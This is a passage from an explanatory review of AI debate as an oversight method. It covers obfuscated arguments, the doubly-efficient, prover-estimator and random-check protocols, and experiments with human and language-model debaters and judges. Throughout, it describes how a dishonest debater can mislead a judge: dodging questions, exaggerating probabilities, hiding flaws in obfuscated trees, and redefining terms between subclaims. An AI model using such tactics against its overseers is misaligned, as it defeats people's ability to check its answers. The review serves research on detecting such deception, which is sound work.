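Another reader proposed that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano called this the obvious next step, but expected the reasons for calling an argument obfuscated to be hard to defend. An expert might say only that they have solved many physics problems and this approach feels messy. Barnes told Filan that she might be suspicious if someone avoided a simple argument about energy in mechanics, but that she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like in quantum physics. An argument can fool the judge even if every expert finds it suspicious.

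*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a way to test whether Alice can answer the questions she claims she can. In the factoring example, Bob multiplies two primes of his own and shows the product to a fresh copy of Alice. If the copy claims that there are no factors in a range where Bob knows there is one, he can continue the debate with that claim and win. This works only if Bob can create problems with known answers that Alice can't tell apart from the real one. He can't do this for some problems, such as puzzles that ask for an input whose hash has a certain form, because making even one solved example is as hard as solving the puzzle.

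A commenter asked why Alice's copy couldn't say "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against her only if Bob's problem was about as hard as the original, and that nobody yet knew how to state this condition usefully.

Another commenter thought obfuscated arguments might be possible only in recognisable circumstances, because the dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error over many leaves. This is easy with prime factors but may be difficult elsewhere. The reply was that weaker versions are common when the task is to find the best example of something. Alice can give the best answer she has found so far, knowing that more work might turn up a better one, and Bob can often beat her by searching longer. Factoring is much harder because the gap between finding nothing and finding a factor is so wide.

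*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still lists obfuscated arguments among the unsolved problems of debate, although later protocols, such as Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, limit the damage from such arguments.

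## How many paths must be checked when debaters have limited computing power

In the tree with 1,024 leaves, one of them false, Bob's guesses were so poor that the judge had to check almost as many paths as there were leaves. Three protocols are meant to improve on this for debaters with limited computing power. The 2023 protocol requires Alice to write out her whole argument. The 2025 protocol lets Bob give probabilities when he doesn't know where the flaw is. The 2026 protocol lets him choose a subclaim at random, but Alice loses if a few errors could overturn her argument.

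### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their 2023 protocol doubly-efficient debate because both the honest debater and the judge do a manageable amount of work. The protocol extends error pointing, in which Bob names one faulty step for the judge to check, to reasoning that depends partly on human judgements, such as whether a contract clause is fair.

If the reasoning has T steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T × log T, only slightly more than it takes to solve the problem without a judge. When people agree about each step, the judge asks a person the same number of questions whether T is a thousand or a billion. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because it can check the written steps until it finds a wrong one.

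The protocol covers any problem for which a person could have checked the complete written reasoning with enough patience. Alice may also propose a plan and then justify it. But the protocol can't handle trees too large to write down, which are the ones where the original proposal was supposed to help most.

An opponent is necessary here because the computation relies on human judgement. An interactive proof lets a fast judge verify a very long computation by questioning a single powerful system. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about such proofs are false for computations that consult a black box, such as a person's judgement.

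People also disagree with one another, so the protocol treats a human judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out one study. She has to state what share of people would agree that the study has a clear flaw, say 75%. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

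Alice's reasoning then continues from an answer drawn at random with the probability she stated. Irving and colleagues had worried that a dishonest debater would choose such random values to suit itself. To prevent this, each debater picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and keep only the fractional part. If the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.3. As long as one debater chooses at random, the other can't bias the result.

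The number of people the judge must ask depends on how much small errors in these probabilities can change the final answer. If an error of one percentage point in each can shift the final probability by at most K points, the judge needs a number of answers proportional to K<sup>2</sup>. K is small if the question is about the average opinion in a large group, but very large if it is about whether an odd number of people in the group said yes, because a single mistaken answer reverses the result. Once K reaches about the square root of T, the protocol no longer saves the judge any effort.

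Even for K = 1, the judge has to check Alice's percentage to within 1/600, and the proof's formula for the sample size gives about 20 million answers. The theorem requires only that this number not grow with T, and a version of the proof written for the proof-checking program Lean uses different constants. So "a constant number of human judgements" can still be a very large number.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

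The 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, again uses trees that are too large to write out. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. After d rounds they reach a leaf, which is the only one the judge has to decide in that debate.

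If neither debater knows which of the earlier tree's 1,024 leaves is false, Bob can say that Alice's top claim is certainly false but that any particular leaf has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true. If Alice calls this chance too low, she gains 1/1,024 when the leaf turns out true and loses 1,023/1,024 when it turns out false. Over 1,024 debates that cover each leaf once, her gains and losses cancel. She profits only if she can tell the false leaf from the true ones better than Bob can.

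An honest Alice needs protection too, since Bob could give low probabilities to true claims. He can't keep doing this down to the leaf, because the judge decides that one. If he switches to accurate estimates partway, they contradict his earlier ones, and Alice earns a reward for pointing out the direction of his error. Rewards grow each round, so this one outweighs her earlier losses.

This works only if a large error about a claim forces Bob to make a noticeable error about one of its subclaims. Suppose a claim depends on a hundred subclaims all being true, and they are. Bob can say that exactly one of them is false but that he doesn't know which. He then gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and the claim a 0% chance. He is wrong by 100 percentage points about the claim but by only one point about each subclaim, so Alice can hardly show that he is wrong.

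Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims can change the probability of the claim by at most ρ × ε. In the example with a hundred subclaims, ρ is 100. An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error.

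If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, she loses, even when both debaters know she is right. This is the safer kind of failure, because instability does not help a dishonest Alice win with a false claim. Mathematical proofs are typically unstable, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate only the claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

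Bob needs a lot of computation to make his estimates because he has to give a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. The theorem allows him an amount of work that grows with q × 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 128 for two subclaims, about 11 billion for ten, and more than 10<sup>91</sup> for 99. A more efficient method might need less work, but the theorem is useful only for narrow trees.

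The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to build Bob. It shows that a good Bob of limited size exists by starting with crude estimates and repeatedly correcting them against the true answers, which would take too much computing power to work out. Training has to find Bob instead. His strategy depends on Alice's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating him several times for each update to Alice. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be misled about a particular one.

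The rewards are also small. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, a correct opening answer earns Alice 1/4,096 of the most she could win in the last round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> debates to get a useful signal. Training would need about q<sup>d</sup> debates if Bob instead picked subclaims at random in the original debate game.

### Checking a random piece of evidence

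Chen, Li, Xun and Brown-Cohen then found a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI system that has done a social science project. Alice, who defends the work, says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. If there are 99 papers, her claim is true only if at least 50 of them are correct and support the assumption.

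Alice lists 66 papers as supporting the assumption. If her claim is false, at most 49 papers do, so at least 17 of her 66 entries are false. Bob can pick an entry at random, without knowing which ones are false, and have about a 26% chance of finding a false one.

If Alice lists only 50 entries, a single false one may be enough to make her conclusion wrong, and a random check has a 2% chance of finding it. Bob can object that such an argument is too sensitive to errors, and Alice then loses immediately.

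Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures this sensitivity. A block is a set of entries that would overturn the claim if all of them were wrong. Bob gives each entry a weight so that the weights in every block add up to at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible total of all the weights. When Alice lists 66 papers, every block contains at least 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 for each is enough, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

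Bob picks an entry with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice is lying about the claim, her false entries form a block, so their weights sum to at least 1 out of a total of ρ. Bob therefore picks a false entry with probability at least 1/ρ. The definition of stability uses the same ρ, which is why both protocols cover the same arguments.

The last column of the table shows ρ<sup>5</sup>, which matters for a tree with five levels.

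| What Alice says about 99 papers | Fewest false entries if she is lying | Chance that one check finds one | ρ | ρ<sup>5</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 support it, 50 needed | 50 | 51% | 2.0 | 30 |
| 80 support it, 50 needed | 31 | 39% | 2.6 | 114 |
| 66 support it, 50 needed | 17 | 26% | 3.9 | 882 |
| 55 support it, 50 needed | 6 | 11% | 9.2 | 64,700 |
| 50 support it, 50 needed | 1 | 2% | 50 | 312.5 million |
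| 99 support it, all 99 needed | 1 | 1% | 99 | 9.5 billion |

Every extra false entry makes a dishonest Alice easier to catch, so her best lie has the smallest margin the rules allow. If the agreed limit on ρ is 4, she must list at least 66 papers, since 65 would give a ρ of about 4.06.

The limit also hurts an honest Alice. If exactly 55 papers support the assumption, her claim is true, but she can't defend it by counting papers and has to find another argument. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural because people should distrust a conclusion that depends on fuzzy judgements and would change if a single judgement changed.

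### From one check to a whole tree

Deciding whether a paper is correct may require another argument, so the debate continues beneath the entry that Bob picked. As long as Alice is defending a false claim, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of moving to another false claim at the next level. After d levels, he reaches a false leaf with probability at least ρ<sup>−d</sup>, and the judge decides it. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the chance of catching a lie in each run is at least 1 in 1,024.

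The debaters therefore have to repeat the debate. Li and colleagues show that the chance of missing a lie becomes negligible after about ρ<sup>d</sup> × log n runs, where n is the length of the question. In the example, 3,070 runs give a 95% chance of catching the lie, and about 14,100 reduce the chance of missing it to one in a million.

At width 99, the tree has 99<sup>5</sup>, or about 9.5 billion, leaves. If deciding a leaf took one minute, the judge would need 51 hours for 3,070 runs and about 18,000 years to read every leaf. The saving is enormous but not exponential, because each further level multiplies the number of runs by four. At depth 10, the judge needs about 3.1 million runs. The number of runs grows roughly as the number of leaves to the power of 0.3. If Bob always knew where the flaw was, one path would be enough at any depth.

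When every subclaim has to be true, ρ equals q and there is no saving. In the obfuscated tree of 1,024 leaves, for example, each claim rested on two subclaims that both had to be true, so ρ was 2, and ten levels give 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. A long chain of reasoning in which each step relies on the one before has the same structure.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for every individual question. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. But an honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim she introduces. With 99 subclaims at each of five levels, she needs 495 answers per run, or about 1.5 million over 3,070 runs.

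The guarantee also assumes that the judge is never wrong about a leaf. If the judge gets 1% of both true and false leaves wrong, even an honest Alice loses about 31 of the 3,070 runs. Distinguishing her from a dishonest Alice with 95% reliability then takes about 120,000 runs, provided the errors are independent.

### Could another protocol need fewer checks?

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask one question at a time. They prove this for a checker who can see the whole tree, talk to Alice and choose each question based on earlier answers.

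If the checker asks m questions, there is always some set of leaves that would overturn the top claim, but the checker has at most an m/ρ<sup>d</sup> chance of asking about any of them. Suppose Alice's argument is false at exactly those leaves. Unless the checker asks about one of them, it can't distinguish her argument from a sound one. To be right 95% of the time on both sound and flawed arguments, the checker needs at least 0.9 × ρ<sup>d</sup> questions. For ρ<sup>d</sup> = 1,024, that is 922 questions, so the 3,070 runs are only about 3.3 times the minimum.

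This applies to each tree if its leaves contain different questions and the sensitivity is at least ρ at every claim. Alice can still reduce the amount of checking needed by finding a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion.

In mathematics, theorists get around such limits by reading the code that computes an answer instead of only asking for answers. Li and colleagues think doing this with human judgement is implausible. They leave open whether some weaker knowledge of how people judge would help, or whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

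### Who does the checking?

The lower bound treats an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker, so it applies to the total number of questions they ask, not the number a person has to answer. In the 2026 protocol, Bob chooses where to look and the judge decides the leaf. If people act as judges, they answer all 3,070 questions.

Bob could instead do almost all the work. Li and colleagues mention in a footnote that doubly-efficient debate needs only one question to human judgement for the same tree. But the debaters then have to go through the whole tree, so the running time grows with q<sup>d</sup>, which Li and colleagues call infeasible in most cases.

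The lower bound also allows a compromise. Bob could run the random checks himself against copies of Alice, predict what a person would say about each leaf, and show the judge only a leaf he thinks is false. For the tree of depth 5, the three arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Leaves a person decides | Leaves Bob checks |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides the leaf in every random run | 3,070 | None |
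| Bob runs the random checks and reports a false leaf | At most 1 | About 3,070 |
| Alice writes out the whole tree and Bob reads it | At most 1 | Up to 9.5 billion |

The compromise looks attractive because 3,070 predictions take an AI system little computation, but it depends on how well Bob can predict people. In their work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that debaters can predict human judgements. During training, the debaters rely on what they have learned about human judgement, and only the judge's questions go to people. The number of human judgements needed therefore depends on how many questions the judge asks, not on how much the debaters compute.

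After training, nobody asks people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that the debate continue whenever someone uses the system, and that users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects.

If Bob wrongly predicts that people would accept a false leaf, no person ever sees the leaf. Running more checks doesn't help, because he will make the same prediction each time. Alice and Bob may well be copies of the same model, in which case they probably share the mistake. People can correct the mistake if they judge the leaves themselves, but then they have to do thousands of checks.

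Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough for the debaters. They also note that developers usually train a reward model to imitate human judgement from a limited number of examples. If such a model acts as judge, even the judge's questions require no human work beyond providing those examples, but the model's errors can decide debates.

### How many debates does training take?

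All these counts are for a single question, but training requires debates about many. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a debater can also choose from 10<sup>400</sup> different sequences of 100 words, so debaters can't learn by trying each one.

In *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) presented joint work on learning to play games of this size. Regret is how much more a player would have won by always using the single strategy that turned out best. If both players in a zero-sum game have low average regret, their average play is close to an equilibrium, so neither could do much better by changing strategy.

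With N possible moves, a known method keeps the average regret after R rounds to about √(ln N / R), ignoring constant factors. If a win is worth 1, reducing the average regret to 0.1 takes about 92,000 rounds for statements of 100 words. Doubling the length of the statements squares the number of possible statements but only doubles the number of rounds. The amount of judging needed in training can therefore grow much more slowly than the size of the game.

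The method still relies on an AI system to search for good moves. In every round, the system has to find the statement that would have done best against everything the opponent has said so far, after adding random noise to the scores. In the analysis, this search counts as one step. Since the judge never scored most of those statements, the system has to predict their scores, just as Bob has to predict what people would say about a leaf.

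Training takes even longer when lies are rarely caught. If lying makes Alice lose only one extra debate in 1,024, an average regret of 0.1 is far too high for us to conclude that she has learned honesty. Her average regret would have to fall below about 1/1,024, which takes nearly a billion rounds by the same formula. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, so actual training might need far fewer.

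## Experiments in which the judge rules on one narrow step

All these counts assume that the debaters can narrow their dispute to one leaf and that the judge can rule on that leaf. Most experiments with AI debate don't test this. *Verdict* (2025), which presents a software library for building automated judges, describes the usual arrangement. Two language models argue for a fixed number of rounds, often three to five, and the judge then reads the whole transcript and picks the more convincing side. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to defend an assigned statement through all three rounds without conceding. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge decides whether Alice's original answer to a mathematics problem is correct, so the whole solution is at issue.

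Experiments like these can show whether a judge benefits from hearing an argument, but not whether the judge's work grows slowly with the depth of the tree, because the debaters never move down one. The first experiments in which the debaters did narrow the question used people instead of AI systems.

### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

The OpenAI team that ran the iceberg debates in 2019 began with a free-form format in which debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters. The team planned to recruit judges from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but these workers tended to rush. The team then switched to more capable judges who could interact with the debaters. Even after an hour, these judges' verdicts weren't reliable either.

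The dishonest debater could usually avoid the weak part of the argument. When asked a direct question, they might ignore it, pretend not to understand it, or call it too vague to answer and ask a different question. The judge then lost track of which objections still needed an answer. In many debates, both sides just kept repeating their most convincing point in slightly different words.

The team therefore made the debaters narrow the dispute. Both now stated an answer and supporting claims at the same time, then wrote objections to each other's claims. The next round dealt only with one of those claims and the objection to it. In the team's example, one debater says there are nine primes up to 20 and the other says eight. They next dispute whether there are five or four up to 10, and finally whether there are two or one between 5 and 10. The judge rules on that last question and may read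 the earlier rounds for context.

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good understanding of physics but little calculation. The team wanted concepts that the debaters understood well but that would confuse a judge. A question about a slinky, the coiled spring toy, caused trouble. Videos clearly showed what the slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why, so the honest debater had nothing to break down into subclaims.

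The judge had to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, and so had to accept any claim both debaters agreed on. The team was fairly sure this rule was not quite right. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection that gives them a better chance, even if the objection is wrong. The honest debater should contest it only if doing so offers a better chance of winning than conceding it and continuing. So the honest debater may concede a false objection, and the judge will then treat it as true.

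The team also considered picking a debater at random to choose the next claim, but found that a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question. The debate might then never reach a claim the judge could understand. Barnes and Christiano therefore made debaters give up part of their score to choose the next claim.

They also changed how the last claim affects the score. Suppose the claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The higher figure looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, which happens 98 times in 100, so training debaters to win as often as possible would teach them to exaggerate. A score based on the logarithms of the two probabilities corrects this. Over 100 debates, the dishonest debater gains 0.02 points in each of the 98 true cases, about 2 in total, and loses 5.3 in each of the two false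 ones, 10.6 in total.

Narrowing can also make it hard for a debater to use a good argument. Barnes once played both sides of a debate about whether one pipe would squirt farther than another. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Her side also had a simpler argument, based on perpetual motion, and a judge who compared the two cases as a whole might have preferred it. But the team didn't want to depend on such comparisons, because it expected them to become unreliable in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

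The judges were another source of error. Barnes and Christiano recruited people through Positly, a service that finds participants for online studies, and many paid too little attention or reasoned poorly. The researchers then added a short test and accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics condition ensured that the judges would still find the debate questions hard. Any success with these judges would therefore apply to careful readers rather than to people in general.

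Neither the team's account of the 2019 debates nor the later update by Barnes and Christiano gives the share of correct verdicts or the time judges took, so it is unclear how close judges came to the target of 90% within ten minutes. The team had given up statistical comparisons with other methods because the comparisons were slow. Instead, it mostly tested new rules internally and looked for ways to break them. This was a good way to find faults, but it did not measure how much effort narrowing saves.

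### Judging steps without seeing the rest

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), by the research organisation Ought, reports accuracy figures from a test of whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was right, or at least 90% confident that it was wrong.

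The expert then built a small argument tree, with subclaims under the main claim and quotations from the review under each subclaim. A second expert picked quotations that counted against the argument. Judges who had not read the review saw a claim and the evidence directly beneath it, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

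For comparison, Ought tried trees of depth 1, with quotations directly under the main claim, and trees of depth 0, where judges saw only the claim.

| Depth | Steps per claim | Judgments per claim | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 17 | 2 of 25 | 26 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 9 of 25 | 24 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 4.2 | 32 | 10 of 24 | 24 of 25 | 69% |

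Accuracy rose with depth, but from depth 1 to depth 2 the method accepted only one more true claim and one fewer false claim. Ought does not consider this difference evidence that the deeper trees work better. At every depth, the method rejected most claims, and someone who rejected all of them would have been right about half the time.

Even these results depend on choices that Ought made after seeing the data. To decide whether a step passed, Ought compared a percentile of the judges' probabilities with a threshold. It chose the percentile and the threshold separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. Accuracy at depth 2 was just under 60% with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and 55% with the median and a threshold of 75%. The choice mattered because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

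Together, the judges may have read more text than the whole review contained. The judge of a main claim at depth 2 saw at most 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of opposing quotations. If the judge of each subclaim saw up to 400 characters, the limit at depth 1, one person judging every step would read about 1,900 characters. A whole review might have 5,000. But an average of 7.5 people judged each step, so together they may have read about 14,000 characters, nearly three times the length of the review.

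A debate could have reduced the number of judgments, because one failed step was enough to reject a claim. An opponent who knew which step the judges would find weakest could have sent them straight to it, and they would have reached the same verdict with about 7.5 judgments instead of 32. Ought did not test this, since its judges decided every step.

A dishonest opponent could use the same shortcut against a true claim. Suppose judges wrongly reject one sound step in ten, independently of the others. They would accept all four steps of a true argument only 66% of the time. At depth 5, which Ought hoped to reach, a tree with three subclaims per claim has 121 steps, and judges would accept them all about three times in a million. An opponent who can predict the judges' mistakes only needs to send them to one step they would wrongly reject. Checking a single path therefore doesn't protect an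 honest debater from the judges' mistakes elsewhere in the tree.

Many of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as one about "slumming brats". Elsewhere, the review makes clear that they are older and that one has graduated from college. But this evidence was scattered through the text, and the second expert had only about 200 characters to correct the impression.

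Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims described the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was reaching people, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic view of history. The judges overlooked this gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because no quotation from the review states what the argument left out. With the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold, nine false claims got through, and in eight of these cases judges had not noticed that evidence was missing.

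Twelve true claims failed under the same settings. For six of them, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree. For example, a reviewer may spend a paragraph describing scenes that make the film's quality clear, although no single sentence praises it. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases.

Larger trees would also give a debater more places to change the meaning of a word. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* warns that if people judge only the leaves, a debater could define the same term differently in different subclaims without anyone noticing. The OpenAI judges could at least look back at earlier rounds. Ought's judges were not supposed to see any other step, but many judged several steps of the same tree. Ought excluded the judgments of people who reported that this had influenced them.

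The choice of claims also limits the results. Ought employees wrote the claims and picked ones that suited trees of depth 2. The reasoning from the reviews to the claims was short, so results might be worse on harder questions.

### Ten minutes to catch up and contribute

Ought limited how many characters its judges saw but didn't report how long the judges took. An earlier experiment, run from September to November 2018, gives a better idea of how much time people can lose to absorbing context. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how 103 programmers volunteered to work in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require a working program. Each player had ten minutes, then handed over the code and a shared document of notes to someone new to the problem.

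The players spent 48 hours on 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes each, and solved four. One of them working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per problem. The comparison is rough because the time was unevenly spread and 15 of the problems had five or fewer players. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that working in relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players, who might improve with practice.

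One player later recalled opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step. Reading the problem and what others had tried sometimes took the full ten-minute turn. If catching up takes eight minutes of each turn, six players do only twelve minutes of new work in an hour. The notes also grow with every turn, so later players have more to read, like a judge who needs all the earlier rounds of a debate.

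The same player made the most progress when someone had already separated out a small task. For one problem about primes, the next step was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which took ten minutes and required no knowledge of the rest of the problem. Other players spent their turns tidying the notes or marking which parts the next person could skip. This work could also save a judge time, though someone still has to do it.

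The longest relay involved 41 players and nearly seven hours of work. It failed, probably because of a single faulty line of code that nobody corrected. In a debate, an opponent would have had a reason to find that line and point it out. But the line set the entry for a number's first digit to "False", and a judge couldn't tell that this was wrong without knowing what the entries record. The judge would therefore need to read more than the disputed line, though far less than the whole history of the problem.

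The relay shows that short tasks may take much longer than expected when people first have to find out what the task is. It had no opponents or judges, so it doesn't measure how much effort a debate would take.

### Training language models to narrow a debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in prover-estimator debate, in which Alice breaks claims into subclaims and Bob estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. They call their experiment the first complete test of the protocol with trained models. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test whose passages are often several thousand words long.

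Alice started from the claim that a particular answer was correct and broke it down until she reached a claim simple enough to check. A more capable language model then checked this final claim in place of the judge. Guan and Hou used GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash in this role, ran each check several times and took the majority verdict.

Alice and Bob began as copies of Llama 3.2, a small model with one billion parameters. Guan and Hou trained them for up to 100 rounds. They updated Bob every round and Alice every fifth round, which fits Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to update Bob more often.

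Neither model learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%. Guan and Hou also tracked his Brier score, the average squared difference between his probabilities and the truth. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. His score fluctuated without clearly improving. In a comparison without training, a few perfect scores came from debates in which Bob had failed to give a valid probability. Alice's rewards were mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed from that of the original model.

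Models with three and eight billion parameters showed similar problems. Training the largest one for 120 rounds took four days. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the leaf was two levels below the top claim. Alice's first subclaim did not properly represent the answer she was defending, and the leaf had no direct connection to that subclaim, so the judge could decide the leaf perfectly and still learn nothing about the answer. Bob's estimates were close to 50% at every level, even though he had the original passage.

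The way Guan and Hou labelled the claims may have added to the problem. They write that the verdict on the leaf also labels the claims on the path above it. But a true leaf doesn't make those claims true. In the tree for the trip to Bali, expedited passport service may take two weeks even if the traveller lacks the visa needed to enter the country. If Bob correctly doubted that the traveller could enter, a label taken from the leaf would mark his doubt as a mistake. Guan and Hou found that the rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness.

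Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, and that rules which make honesty the best strategy may not lead models to learn it. Their results don't establish this. Alice barely changed during training, so the experiment can't show what she would do if she learned to respond to her rewards. Models too weak to build a sensible argument could also produce the same results, and they list model size and computing power among the study's limitations.

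They also kept the trees shallow to save computation, and did not test how the results change with depth. They did not report how many leaves the judge model decided in total, or how accurate the final answers were on new questions. They had planned to compare their system with a single model answering directly and with an ordinary debate in which a challenger chooses the path, but reported no accuracy for either.

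Guan and Hou recommend that future work start with leaves that a simple program can check, such as whether a phrase appears in the passage. They would then train Bob on a fixed set of sensible subclaims before letting Alice learn as well. They would move on to deep trees with hidden flaws only if that worked.

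## Experiments in which short quotations replace a long text

In many debate experiments, only the debaters have read a long source text. They quote short passages from it, a program checks that the quotations are genuine, and the judge reads the whole exchange before picking an answer. This saves the judge from reading most of the text, but there is no argument tree with branches to skip.

The idea goes back to the first paper on debate, in which Irving and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier to judge handwritten digits from only six pixels. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection, and have 784 pixels each, so the judge saw less than 1% of an image. With six pixels picked at random from the digit, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing the pixels, one of them honest and the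 other trying to mislead the judge. Neither program commented on the pixels, so the improvement came entirely from which ones they chose.

Debate experiments on text usually take their questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Guan and Hou also used. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) designed it so that skimming would not be enough. The question writers had read the entire passage, and people working under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions. Passages average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Most of the debates use old science-fiction stories, which few judges will have read. The researchers also reduce the four possible answers to two, the right one and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

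### Judges who could look at the story

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for one answer or the other. Each argument could have up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations of up to 250 characters. The judges, 194 Mechanical Turk workers, had 90 seconds per question and could also look through the story in that time.

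For some questions the judges had only the story, and for others they also had the quotations or both the quotations and the arguments. The accuracy ranges in the table reflect different ways of choosing the wrong answer.

| What the judge could see | Accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 62.5–70.2% | 69 seconds |
| Story and quotations | 72.3–74.0% | 54 seconds |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 67.7–71.7% | 57 seconds |

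The quotations made judges faster and more accurate, but adding the arguments brought no further improvement. Two arguments with all their quotations come to at most 2,500 characters, about 9% of a typical story. Reading the whole story at 250 words a minute would take around 20 minutes, and all the judges spent about a twentieth of that. More time would probably not have changed the result, since pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey afterwards, 21 had ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them too misleading.

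These writers had not seen each other's arguments, so they had not rebutted them. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments. One question was why an alien ship that has captured some people doesn't want them harmed. The right answer was that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was the same but with bounty hunters in place of the masters.

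The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that this is typical of bounty hunters. The quotation is genuine and fits both answers. The opposing writer said that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no short quotation can prove that. In the second round, a writer found a better quotation, in which the ship explains that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

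In the main experiment, these counter-arguments did not help judges overall. Sixteen judges, chosen for their performance in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could decline to answer. They gave the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and the quotations alone, 72.8% with the first arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. These differences are not statistically significant. In the pilot, where judges at first couldn't see the story, the same people typically took 73 seconds to judge the opening arguments and another 56 seconds for the counter-arguments.

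The arguments were fairly good, scoring above 7 out of 10 on average when members of the research team rated a sample. But the comparison was demanding, because the judges without arguments had the same quotations and could search the same story. The two studies therefore tested whether arguments help people who already have the evidence. In later experiments, judges could not read the story.

### Debates between people

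Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to take turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. In nine out of ten debates, the judge's starting probability was within five percentage points of 50%, so nearly everything the judge knew came from the debaters.

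Judges were right in 84% of debates and in 74% of consultancies with a single adviser. The earlier figure of 68% for the relative length of debates is based on the number of rounds, which averaged 2.7 in debates and 4.0 in consultancies. But a round of debate contained more text. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average number of characters per round gives about 3,560 characters written by the debaters in a debate and about 4,020 by the adviser in a consultancy. Measured in characters, debates were 89% as long.

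The stories averaged 27,700 characters, and the debaters' text was about 13% as long. Quotations in debates made up only 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% in consultancies, so judges of debates saw less of the story but were more accurate. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

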